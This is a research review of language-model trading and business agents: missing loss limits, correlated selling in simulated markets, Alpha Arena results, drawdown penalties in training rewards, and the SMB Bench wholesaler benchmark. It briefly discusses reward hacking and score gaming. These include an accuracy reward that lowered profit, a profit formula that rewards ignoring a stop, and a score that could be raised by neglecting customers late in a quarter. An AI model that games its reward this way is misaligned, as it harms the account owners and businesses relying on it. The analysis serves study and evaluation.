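Many published trading agents rely on the model to control losses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed fifteen academic designs and examined the code of the seven that had released it. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss, a cap on position size or a drawdown limit outside the model. Six of the fifteen papers described some way of containing losses, but none described limits that would apply whatever the model decided.

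In some cases, the code contains less protection than the paper describes. The QuantAgent paper includes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither. In TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, the report has a field where the model enters a stop-loss price, but nothing in the code sells when the price reaches that level. A reader of the report might reasonably think the account had a working stop-loss, but it would work only if someone added code to execute it.

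None of the seven programs can place orders either. They are research prototypes that produce decisions or test strategies on old prices, so the missing limits may not have cost anyone money. A company that connects one to a brokerage account might add its own limits, as Hygentra did. The danger is that someone connects one without noticing that it has no limits.

Wang and Saxena also tested what different limits would do if many agents traded the same stock. They first showed three models the same market conditions with different purchase prices, so the shares were either newly bought or 3% below what the agent had paid. With no news, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of its answers when the price had just dropped 6% and the shares were already below their purchase price. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek's response is the opposite of holding on to losing shares, but the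 test used a few repeated answers in each condition and did not put the model through a run of losses.

They then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek. A large outside sale that would have lowered the price by 9.2% on its own lowered it by 17.3%, because the agents sold as the price fell. When the harness stopped each agent from trading after it had lost 3% of the value of a full position, the price fell by 9.2%.

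Stops that sold the shares at the same 3% loss made price drops far worse. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first agents to reach their stops sold, which pushed the price down to other agents' stops and triggered more selling. A limit that freezes an agent can therefore have the opposite effect on the market from one that sells its holdings.

For the owner of one small account, the choice between selling and freezing is less clear. Selling a few shares won't move a busy market, and an agent that freezes, meaning it stops trading without selling, leaves its owner exposed to further losses. Freezing works better in the simulation because hundreds of agents sell the same thinly traded stock at nearly the same time, and because the price recovers.

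In the first DX Research Group fleet, at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes on 3,878 occasions. Barton and colleagues suspect that the shared model, prompts and market data all contributed to these clustered sales. A company that runs thousands of similar agents should test its stops on all of them together, because a stop that protects one account triggers a sale that may lower the price for the next.

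### Alpha Arena

In the first season of Alpha Arena, one of the best-known live contests, the startup Nof1 gave six models the same instructions and $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. According to ForkLog, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six accounts lost about 30%.

Nof1 then ran four contests in which eight models traded American technology stocks for two weeks. Each model received $10,000 per contest. Business Standard reports that six of the 32 results were profitable and that the accounts lost about a third of their money overall.

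Models given the same prompt behaved very differently. In the contest that let them see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Grok's result was the best of all 32. Trading costs alone can make this difference matter. If each trade cost 0.02% of the account, 158 trades would use up about 3% of it and 1,418 about 25%.

The Alpha Arena results complicate the finding from the DX Research Group fleets that settings explain most behaviour. Users of those fleets set the trading frequency, and nearly all the agents ran on one model. In Alpha Arena, different models received the same prompt, and their number of trades differed by a factor of nine. A model's own tendencies may matter most when its user leaves a choice open.

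The number of trades doesn't show how either model reacted to losses. Qwen may have traded rapidly from the first day, or sped up after losing money. Distinguishing the two would require the time of each trade and the account's value before it.

One of the four contests, Monk Mode, is more relevant to drawdowns than the others because, according to ForkLog, it emphasised preserving capital and managing risk. If the models lost less in Monk Mode, that would suggest that a poorly stated goal caused part of their losses in the other contests.

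The published totals combine all four contests, so they can't show whether Monk Mode's instructions to protect money worked. Grok's winning result came from another contest, which leaves at most five profitable results for Monk Mode, so at least three of its eight models failed to make money. They may still have lost less than they would have without the instructions, and their maximum drawdowns would better measure whether the instructions worked.

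Nof1 has a commercial interest too, since it is building a system that lets retail traders create their own agents. Its founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that models can't make money without sophisticated software around them. Nof1 is fairly open about the weaknesses of its first season, and in its own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, it promises more controls and more statistical rigour in later seasons. Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt affected how the models traded, according to Naja and colleagues' summary of that account.

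### One market history and few controls

Live records are short and cover few of the conditions an agent may face. The Alpha Arena stock contests lasted two weeks, the first DX Research Group fleet traded for 21 days, and the data on the second fleet cover about ten weeks. The Hygentra study is the longest, at six and a half months, but it includes only one large fall in the price of Bitcoin (about 29%) and one recovery.

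Thousands of trades don't make up for this, because agents that trade on the same day face the same market. In the Hygentra study, the agents also traded in two parallel runs from May. For 31% of the positions in the second run, the same agent already held the same bet in the first.

Luck also has a large effect on individual results. Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules fifteen minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second gained $21. They also found a spread of about $3,500 between groups of agents with identical prompts. In another test, they showed models the same situation three times and required a trade. Two Qwen models changed their choice in 90% to 95% of cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. If one Qwen agent doubles its stake after a loss and another cuts it, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

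The most serious gap in these live studies is that none of them randomly varied what an agent knew about its losses. An agent that becomes cautious in a falling market may be reacting to its own losses, to the falling prices, or to its owner's new instructions. TradeArena separated some of these causes by comparing true, placebo and hidden reports, but it used recorded prices.

A live market can't be repeated, but many accounts can trade in it at the same time. A company could therefore compare agents that have lost money with agents that start from the same balance, which the slot-machine study could not do. When an account has fallen by, say, 10%, the company could make two paper-trading copies, one whose record includes the losses and one whose record begins at the current balance. The copies would be identical otherwise and would trade at the same live prices. A fleet like DX Research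 Group's, with around a hundred agents active at once, would be large enough to start.

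## Training experiments that change the reward

Copying a live account can show how a model responds to losses, but not whether its training taught it that response. To find that out, a researcher would train two copies of a language model with different rewards and compare what they do after losing money. Published trading experiments come close to this test but don't fully carry it out. In some, the language model only reads the news while a separate program learns to trade, so the results show how the reward affects that program, but little about how it would affect a language model.

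### Better predictions and lower profits

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to predict whether the next day's Bitcoin market would be bullish, bearish or roughly flat, based on daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They first trained it on past examples with the correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and scoring the format of its answers the same way.

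The trained model predicted significantly better than the original. In simulated trading, however, *The Losing Winner* reports that it earned a lower total return.

Like the hobbyist's Bitcoin agent, a trader can win most of its bets and still lose money. In this made-up example, two traders each make 100 trades with their whole account:

| | Trades won | Gain per win | Loss per losing trade | Points for accuracy | Change in account |
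|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 60 | 1% | 2% | 60 | −19% |
| Trader B | 45 | 2% | 1% | 45 | +40% |

A reward for accuracy favours Trader A. A correct prediction scores the same whether it was for a small rise or a crash, and regardless of how much money was at stake.

Jang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't want. The model did exactly what it was rewarded for, though, so the fault lies in the choice of score. The reward also didn't include the account balance, so training didn't favor any particular response to a loss. They compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on profit, so the lower return could partly be bad luck on one price history.

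*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an agent's forecasts fixed and added explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. These rules improved the agent's results in a replay of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The sample is modest, but the result supports the view that good forecasts are only part of good trading.

### A penalty for being in a drawdown

A designer who cares about drawdowns can put them in the reward. Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, use this reward for each trading day:

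reward = λ × (change in account ÷ starting account) − α × drawdown²

Here λ sets the weight on profit and α the weight on drawdown. With their α of 0.1, the penalty is:

| Drawdown | Calculation | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.10² | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.1 × 0.20² | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.1 × 0.40² | 0.016 |

Doubling the drawdown quadruples the penalty, which the trader pays every day until the account is back at its peak.

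Squaring the drawdown also discourages loss chasing. Suppose an account is 20% below its peak and the trader can take a fair bet that would leave it either 10% or 30% below. The bet raises the average penalty from 0.004 to 0.005, so the trader should decline. If the penalty were proportional to the drawdown, the bet would not change the average.

The trader can respond this way only if it can determine its drawdown, which depends on the account's past values. Yerra and Allam's trader receives its cash, share holdings, current prices, technical indicators and news scores, but not the account's peak value, and the network they describe has no memory. The reward therefore penalizes drawdowns that the trader can't observe directly.

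The language model in this system, GPT-4o, rated about 40,000 news articles from 1 to 5 for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. A separate neural network learned to trade thirty NASDAQ stocks using those ratings. Because GPT-4o never traded, the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

The drawdown penalty did not make the trader cautious. From 2019 to 2023, the trader gained 190% with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, while a portfolio with equal amounts of all thirty stocks gained 244% with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. When the market fell in 2022, the trader lost 39% and the equal portfolio lost 29%.

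Yerra and Allam ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They replaced the news ratings with neutral values, one kind at a time and then all together, and the maximum drawdown stayed between 42.5% and 43.8%. None of the ablations removed the drawdown penalty, so it might have prevented an even deeper drawdown or had no effect.

Adding forced selling to a penalty has not helped much either. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) describes a trading program that ignored a language model's warnings and followed price momentum. The paper's system, Risk-First, adds a filter for unreliable warnings, a reward penalty for dangerous exposure and a circuit breaker that forces the program to sell. Together, the three reduced the maximum drawdown from 58.37% to 56.09%, while returns rose.

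That is a very small improvement. An account needs a 140% gain to recover from the larger drawdown and 128% to recover from the smaller one. Forced selling ought to limit losses more than this, so the circuit breaker may have triggered late, or the program may have bought again while prices were still falling. Because the three changes were made together, the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, again only supplied signals to another learner.

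### Training a language model to respect a stop

*Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, provides more direct evidence because the language model itself learns to trade. Li trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. For each trade, the model outputs the number of shares, a target price and a stop.

The training method has the model write six answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those scoring above the average more likely. In the first stage, the scores cover format, length, factual accuracy and compliance with trading rules. The second stage adds a score for profit, which makes up 60% of the total, while compliance with trading rules makes up 16%.

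The profit score compares two simulated accounts over the next five trading days, one that follows the model's decision and one that does nothing. It depends on the path of the price as well as its final level. Suppose the model buys a share at $100 with a stop at $95, and the price closes at $98, $94, $99, $103 and $106. The simulated account sells at $95 on the second day and takes a loss, although the share ends the week higher.

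One of the trading rules directly scores the response to a loss. When the price of a share the agent holds has fallen to its stop or below, the rule gives:

| Decision | Points |
|---|---|
| Sell | +0.45 |
| Hold | −0.30 |
| Buy more | −0.40 |

This rewards accepting the loss and gives the lowest score to adding to a losing position. However, the profit score can favor waiting over selling. Suppose a $10,000 account holds 20 shares with a stop at $95. The price has already fallen to $90, and the next day it closes below $95 again. Li's formula values an account that does nothing as if it had sold at $95, a price that is no longer available, so selling everything at $90 looks $100 worse than waiting.

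After Li's scaling and weights, that difference lowers the model's score by 0.36 points. The trading rules can offset at most 0.32 points of that. If the training code follows the published formula, the model would score higher in this case by ignoring its stop. Valuing the waiting account at prices it could actually get would fix the problem.

Li tested the models on five stocks over 101 trading days, from November 2025 to March 2026. The harness treated an invalid answer, such as an order the account couldn't afford, as a decision to hold.

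| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 1.22% | 10.22% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 1.96% | 9.23% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 0.52% | 5.66% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 0.90% | 2.59% | 98.7% |
| Buying and holding | 3.14% | 13.09% | – |

Llama's results are weak evidence of improvement. More than two-thirds of its answers were invalid even after training, so the harness often kept it from trading. Li also trained versions of Llama for half as long and twice as long, and their returns were 1.33% and 1.31%. Li considers differences of that size similar to the variation between runs.

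Qwen's drawdown fell by more than half. Nearly all its answers were valid, so invalid orders can't explain the fall. But the model may have learned to invest less rather than to respond better to losses. A savings account paying 3% a year would have earned about 1.2% over the same period, more than Qwen did, with no drawdown.

In another experiment, Li removed the scores for position size and retrained Llama to invest either everything or nothing. Its return rose to 3.17% and its maximum drawdown to 12.19%. This comes closest to comparing two rewards on one language model, but Li also changed the prompt, the allowed trades and the practice accounts. An agent that can only invest everything or nothing would probably have deeper drawdowns whatever its reward. Li left retraining a model without the stop-loss rule for future work.

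One example does show the trained Llama obeying a stop. It held JPMorgan shares with a stop at $300, and with the price at $293.55, it wrote that it should therefore sell. The shares fell another 2.1% over the next five trading days. But the model sold 3.24 shares, which it calculated by dividing a tenth of the account by the share price, a way to size a purchase. It seems to have learned that it should sell without learning how much. Li doesn't show what the original model would have done here.

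The training also leaves out long losing runs. Each practice prompt contains an invented account that has no connection to the model's earlier decisions. The model can learn what to do with one losing position, but it never trains on a drawdown that its own trades caused. Training in a continuing simulation, such as the small-business benchmark SMB Bench, could include such drawdowns.

### Whether a final reward teaches an agent to keep track

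If an agent is scored only at the end of a long run, on whether it stayed within a drawdown limit, it has to keep track of its peak to do well. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, shows that a final reward may not teach an agent to track such a quantity, even if the agent is capable of it.

In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones and wins if the final number of ones is even. It chooses about half the digits, and the rest are random. To play well, it needs to track whether the count of ones so far is odd or even.

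A random digit later in the sequence makes an odd or even total equally likely, whatever the agent chose earlier, so an agent that doesn't yet react to later digits gets almost no useful feedback on its early choices. Tracking the count would help only if the agent also used it to choose later digits, and it hasn't learned to do either.

Allchin trained small neural networks with memory on 153 randomly generated tasks and checked whether their internal numbers revealed the quantity they needed to track. In 103 of the tasks, as in the odd-or-even game, no digit erased the effect of earlier ones. The networks failed to track the quantity well enough in 86 of those tasks and in 20 of the other 50, where different histories could lead to the same situation. When Allchin trained the same kind of network on the right answers, it could track the quantities almost perfectly, so the networks had enough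 capacity.

An account's peak is more like the quantities in the easier group, because a new high replaces the old one. If one account has peaked at $100 and another at $110, and both then rise to $120, both have a peak of $120 and their earlier peaks no longer matter. The number of losing trades since the start is closer to the harder group, because no later trade erases a loss from the count. Allchin's results are a reason to check whether an agent has learned its peak, but they don't show that agents will usually fail to learn it.

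Allchin also ran preliminary tests on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which had to choose without writing out any reasoning. Even when Allchin trained them directly to report a running count with at least three possible values, they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over guessing after 8 digits, and 13% to 25% after 24. The larger models did no better on the longer sequences.

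These older models faced an unusually hard version of the problem. A trading agent can usually write itself a short note, such as "peak: $120", and its harness can also calculate the peak and put it in every prompt. In one of Allchin's counting tasks, an extra signal that revealed the answer on a tenth of the steps raised the networks' score from 50% to 90% of the best possible. Showing a trading agent its peak is much easier than relying on a final reward to train it to track the peak.

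A model can encode the quantity it needs and still play badly. In six runs with a Qwen model on another counting task, five came close to the best possible score, but four of those later scored below random play. Allchin examined the internals of two of the failed models and found that they still encoded the count.

### When an agent learns not to trade

An account that stays in cash can never have a drawdown, so an agent can get the highest reward by barely trading if the penalty for drawdowns is heavy enough.

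Yerra and Allam's formula shows how much depends on the weights. Take an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, and suppose the account is at its peak. If the agent stakes a share x of its money and considers only this bet, its expected reward is

0.10 × λ × x − 0.045 × x²

The best stake is 1.11 × λ, up to the whole account:

| Weight on profit, λ | Best stake |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% |
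| 0.09 | 10% |
| 1 | 100% |

The Kelly stake for this bet is 10% of the bankroll. With the same drawdown penalty, the agent might stake almost nothing, 10% or everything, depending on how much weight the designer gives profit in the reward.

The published value of λ is 0.0001, which should make the trader take very little risk, yet it had a 42.5% drawdown. Either the training did not produce the behaviour that the reward favoured, or the program weighted profit differently from the published formula. This mismatch is another reason not to treat the results as a fair test of drawdown penalties.

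In Li's early training runs, the model was too cautious and reduced all its purchases to trivial amounts, because a tiny purchase broke no rules and earned a small positive score. Li then penalised any purchase worth less than 2% of the account. The penalty discourages meaningless trades, but it can also punish an agent that has good reason to risk very little, like the football bettor that staked a penny when it had no edge.

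A penalty for doing nothing can cause the opposite problem. *FINRS* (Liu and Dang, 2025) includes such a penalty in its feedback to GPT-4o, without training it. The feedback uses M, the sum of the price changes over the following 1, 7 and 30 days. An agent that leaves its position unchanged scores −M², while one that changes it scores its new number of shares times M.

Suppose the agent holds five shares and M is −$10:

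| Decision | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep five shares | −100 |
| Buy one more | −60 |
| Sell one | −40 |
| Sell all five | 0 |

When a share is falling, the reward is correctly highest for selling everything, but it is higher for buying more than for holding. The feedback can therefore push an agent that is reluctant to sell towards adding to its losses. It also penalizes an agent for keeping a share that rises.

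Liu and Dang report that removing this feedback increased the maximum drawdown from 42% to 59% for Tesla, from 18% to 26% for Apple and from 37% to 52% for Amazon. There is reason to doubt these figures, because they also report a 69% drawdown for holding Amazon shares during a test in March and April 2025, when the stock fell by far less. In addition, the score uses prices from up to 30 days later, so an agent could fairly receive it only after a month, halfway through the test. If the figures are right, feedback in a prompt can reduce drawdowns without any training.

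Low drawdown alone doesn't show whether a reward has taught an agent to judge bets well or just to avoid trading. To find out, a researcher could offer the trained agent both good and bad bets with known odds, once when its balance is at its peak and again after a loss. An agent with good judgement would decline the bad bets and still take the good ones, with smaller stakes if it has a drawdown limit. An agent that has learned to avoid trading would decline both.

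## Training environments for delayed consequences and early stopping

In SMB Bench, an environment from the company Oro AI, a model's decisions can affect later orders, whereas decisions in Li's training runs had no effect on the next practice account. The model buys fresh produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days, and customers who receive less than they ordered may order less for weeks afterwards. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* uses this environment to test leading models and to train a smaller one.

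### How poor service costs money later

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. Each morning, the model starts a new conversation in which it receives a status report and its notebook. It can search the sales records, check suppliers' prices, order stock and update its notes. The simulator then runs the rest of the day.

The model also chooses whether to switch on "cover" for each customer, which determines what happens when the warehouse can't fill that customer's order. With cover, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Without it, the customer receives less and gets 5% of the missing goods' value as compensation.

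Suppose a restaurant orders 10 kg of tomatoes at $3 per kg, the wholesale price is $2 per kg, and the warehouse has only 6 kg. With cover on, the business buys the other 4 kg locally for $20 and sells them for $12, losing $8. With cover off, it sends only 6 kg and pays 60 cents in compensation. A model that maximizes only today's profit will leave cover off. But if the restaurant then cuts its orders, the business loses $1 of profit on each kilogram it no longer sells. Cover costs $7.40 more today, so it is worth buying if it saves more than 7.4 kg of later orders.

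Customers in the simulation can react strongly. One who receives 10% too little for three weeks ends up cutting its orders by about two-thirds.

The sales records can also lead the model to underestimate demand, because they don't include shoppers who found the shelf empty. If a product sells 9 kg on a day when its shelf is empty for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18 kg. A model that orders only enough to match recorded sales will keep running out.

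The 18 tasks consist of six businesses, each in three versions:

- In a normal quarter, customers don't react to short deliveries.
- In a customer-loss quarter, they do.
- In a supplier-shock quarter, they also react, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from Day 21.

All three versions look identical to the model on the first morning. The researchers call the last two "changed quarters". They started with 42 candidate tasks and kept only changes that, in at least four of the six businesses, would clearly hurt a buyer who ignored them. The results therefore cover business problems that are expensive to ignore, not a typical sample.

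The score is the change in the business's value over the quarter, minus an allowance for customers' reduced orders at the end. Without that allowance, a model could raise its score by neglecting customers in the last few weeks, because the quarter would end before most of the damage appeared.

### Three models ahead of a fixed rule

The researchers ran 16 models three times on each task. Five of the 864 runs failed for technical reasons, which left 859. For comparison, they also ran three programs that use no language model. The first, a fixed rule, always orders enough to meet recent demand plus a small buffer. The second, a scripted expert, follows wholesalers' usual practices and covers every customer from the first day. The third, a solver, makes its decisions using information about the future.

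| Buyer | All 18 tasks | 6 normal quarters | 12 changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | $16,923 | – | – |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,427 | $9,764 | $3,259 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
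| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only three models did better on average than a rule that can't adapt, and even the best model earned about $3,000 less than the scripted expert. The table omits seven models, all of which finished between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

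The three leaders got ahead in different ways. Astra and Carbon beat the fixed rule by about $2,000 in changed quarters and by little or nothing in normal ones. Fable 5.2 beat it by about $2,500 in normal quarters but only $48 in changed ones. Carbon had cover switched on for every customer by Day 14 in all its normal and customer-loss runs. Like insurance, this costs something in a calm quarter and pays off in a bad one. It is a good policy, but a model can follow it without noticing that customers are leaving.

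The researchers looked more closely at nine of the models, all of which bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42%. Models tended to earn less in runs where they bought less. In 136 cases, a model wrote down a demand forecast, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. Astra, for example, noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, but broccoli then ran out on nine of the next ten days.

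*KellyBench* found a similar gap between plans and bets, but SMB Bench can replay a quarter exactly, so the researchers could check whether the plans were good. They found 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that it should stock more after a shortage, but the models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the planned orders, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of quarterly sales.

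### From losing customers to acting in time

To respond to a loss of customers, a model must detect that orders are falling, identify its own short deliveries as the cause, and protect the customers before they cut their orders much further. The researchers checked for the last two steps in 323 quarters of customer loss or supplier shock across the nine models.

| Step | Quarters that reached it | Quarters lost at this step |
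|---|---|---|
| Customers react to short deliveries | 323 | – |
| The model links falling orders to its short deliveries in writing | 69 (21.4%) | 254 |
| It covers all six customers within three mornings of that note | 12 (3.7%) | 57 |

Noticing the decline was not counted separately, so the 254 quarters lost at the first step include some in which the model noticed it but blamed something else, and may include others in which it didn't notice. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on Day 33 and didn't switch on cover until Day 71.

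Some of the 254 runs had no problem to diagnose. Gemini 4 Argon had covered every customer by Day 14 in all 18 of its customer-loss runs, so in most of them it had no reason to record a diagnosis later. The 3.7% figure therefore understates how well the models did, since preventing the loss is better than responding to it promptly.

Models may also have sometimes diagnosed the problem without leaving a record that the researchers could see. Most companies that sell access to models provide only a summary of the model's reasoning. In 91 cases where Astra or Sol wrote in its notebook why it had held back an order, the summary omitted the reason.

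The second step is better evidence of a failure to act, because the model had already written down the cause. Grok 4.7 still lowers the overall rate considerably, since it made the connection in 26 runs and never acted on it within three days. Among the other eight models, 12 of 43 diagnoses (28%) led to action in that time. The test is also strict, because a model that protected five of the six customers, or all six on the fourth morning, would fail.

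Grok's notes suggest that one reason for delay is waiting for evidence of harm. After eight days of records, it wrote that "local cover will remain off until demand destruction is observed". By the time that evidence arrives, customers have already cut their orders, although asking for it sounds reasonable. Grok wrote the same thing in the normal version of that business, where leaving cover off did no harm.

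### Adapting or drifting

A model may switch on more cover during a customer-loss quarter in response to its customers, or because it does so in every quarter as it gains experience. To distinguish the two, the researchers measured how much each model's cover rose between Day 14 and Day 88 in customer-loss quarters, then subtracted the rise in normal quarters of the same businesses.

| Model | Rise in customer-loss quarters | Rise in normal quarters | Difference (95% interval) |
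|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25.7 points | 5.4 points | +20.2 (−3.8 to +44.2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.3 | 2.5 | +6.8 (−2.8 to +17.9) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.2 | 25.6 | −12.4 (−34.8 to +9.8) |

Fable 5.1's cover rose by 13 points, but it rose by twice as much when no customer was reacting, so the rise is better explained as drift than as adaptation. Fable 5.2 shows the opposite pattern and may well have adapted, although its interval includes zero. None of the 15 models with usable data had an interval entirely above zero.

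With 18 runs of each kind per model, this test could easily miss a real effect. It also can't detect adaptation before Day 14, or in models like Carbon that already had full cover. A broader count suggests some response. The nine models made a large mid-quarter change to their cover in 20% of the quarters where customers reacted and in 11% of normal quarters, so roughly half of the changes in the quarters where customers reacted would probably have happened anyway.

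In the clearest example, the agent in one Gemini 4 Argon run covered two customers on Day 2, accidentally leaving the other four as a comparison group. By Day 10, the agent detected that the two covered customers were ordering as usual while the other four had roughly halved their orders, and it covered those four that morning.

### Rewarding one morning and copying good runs

The researchers then tried to train a model to do better. They trained it on four of the businesses, used a fifth to choose instructions and methods, and kept the sixth hidden until the end.

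Their first attempt rewarded a single skill, restocking onions, and scored each morning's decision separately. The scores rose but profit over the full quarter fell, as the myopic-reward explanation predicts. Products share delivery fees, storage space and cash, so a good decision about onions can be bad for the business as a whole. In some early versions, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter because it had no room.

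Next, the researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B, an older open model, to imitate 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable runs by leading models. It became much better at predicting the next piece of text in similar runs. But when it took over 24 businesses from Day 60, it broke down in 17 of them, mostly by writing malformed commands, and never earned more than the original model had.

This is probably because the public records contain the leading models' actions but not their private reasoning. Astra makes about 26 calls a day, and the trained model copied that pace without the reasoning Astra used to keep track of them. In the seven runs it finished, the trained model earned $1,284 more on average than the untrained version, with a standard error of $1,763, so even that gain could be chance.

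### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

For reinforcement learning, the researchers switched to Qwen3.8-27B and used the old runs as starting points instead of examples to copy. They restored a business to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 and had the model finish the quarter from there four times. Each attempt scored 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run, and 0 if it earned less or crashed.

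As in Li's training, the model becomes more likely to repeat attempts that beat their group's average. Here the weight on each attempt is

(score − group average) ÷ group average

A negative weight makes the model less likely to repeat the attempt.

| Attempts that succeeded | Weight on each success | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 |
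| 3 of 4 | +0.33 | −1 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

When all four attempts in a group fail, each score equals the average, so every weight is zero. (The researchers add a tiny number to the average to avoid dividing by zero.) One attempt may have missed the target by $50 and another by $5,000, but both get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. All four attempts failed in 7 of the 16 groups. In another group, all four succeeded, which also made every weight zero, so only half the groups contributed to the training.

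A reward in dollars would distinguish a near miss from a disaster. The researchers tried one, scoring a crash as a loss of about $65,000 and comparing each attempt with the average of the other three. Suppose three attempts lose $20,000 each and the fourth crashes. For each attempt that didn't crash, the other three average a loss of $35,000. Training therefore strongly reinforces all three for doing $15,000 better than that average, even though they did badly.

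On the same starting mornings, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the binary reward. The surviving attempts were often long-winded, and the researchers suspect that reinforcing them caused more outputs to exceed the length limit. The two methods also calculated their weights differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dollar scores.

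*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) has agents run a simulated online clothes shop. In the official score, the minimum for business results is zero. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B almost always scored zero, so its attempts were nearly indistinguishable. For training, the researchers lowered that minimum to −2, which ranked the failing shops against each other.

After training on five short tasks, the model's average score on eleven longer, unseen tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that made a profit rose from 3% to 72%. Raghuvanshi and colleagues attribute most of the gain to shipping orders on time and handling returns, since the model still did little repricing or restocking. The model also made better use of its limited turns. But in 8 of 99 runs, all on one kind of task, the trained model stopped using its tools after about twelve half-day periods. The untrained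 model never did this.

### What the written instructions contributed

Much of the improvement in the SMB Bench study came from better instructions. The table shows how Qwen3.8-27B did on the fifth business as the researchers revised the instructions. Each quarter the model failed to finish counted as a $25,000 loss.

| Setup | Quarters finished | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 78% | −$8,599 |
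| With a formula for hidden demand and general advice | 58% | −$15,188 |
| With limits on calculations and calls per response | 100% | −$967 |
| With cover from the first day and a cap on stock | 92% | $1,216 |
| Same instructions, after reinforcement learning | 100% | $2,419 |

The general advice initially made things worse, because the model wrote such long responses that several runs hit the length limit. The later instructions fixed this and added two rules the researchers had worked out from the training businesses: to cover every customer from the first day, and to stock no more of a product than the business could sell before having to mark it down.

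When the researchers allowed exceptions to the first rule on cost grounds, the average result fell to −$4,473. The model went back to switching cover on and off for individual products, and short deliveries rose from 8 kg to 456 kg per quarter. Each exception can look sensible on the day, as in the tomato example, but the losses come later.

The gain from reinforcement learning on this business is doubtful because it depends on one quarter that the untrained model failed to finish. Among finished quarters, with the three conditions weighted equally, the untrained model averaged $3,279 and the trained model averaged $2,419.

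### Results on an unseen business

The sixth business was a fairer test because the researchers had not used it to make any choices. The trained and untrained models received identical instructions, and each played four quarters of each kind.

| Quarters | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| Customer loss | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Supplier shock | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
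| All 12 | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model lost less in all three conditions, but the overall difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. Its average was better than that of 8 of the 16 models in the main test, but those models didn't have the extra instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped. Astra made $1,969 on the same business.

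The change in behaviour is more convincing. The untrained model switched off cover an average of 5.8 times per quarter, and the trained one did so once. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. In the untrained model's worst quarter, a customer placed a normal order for onions after a partly short delivery. The model concluded that short deliveries did no harm and switched off cover 31 times in two days. This led to 441 kg of short deliveries and a loss of nearly $14,000 for the quarter.

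Training mainly made the model better at sticking to a policy. It barely changed how often the model recognised that empty shelves were hiding demand (85% before and 86% after). The model had already been instructed to protect every customer, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to recognise this need for itself. The practice runs began on Day 60 or later, so the model never trained on the consequences of its own decisions from the first two months.

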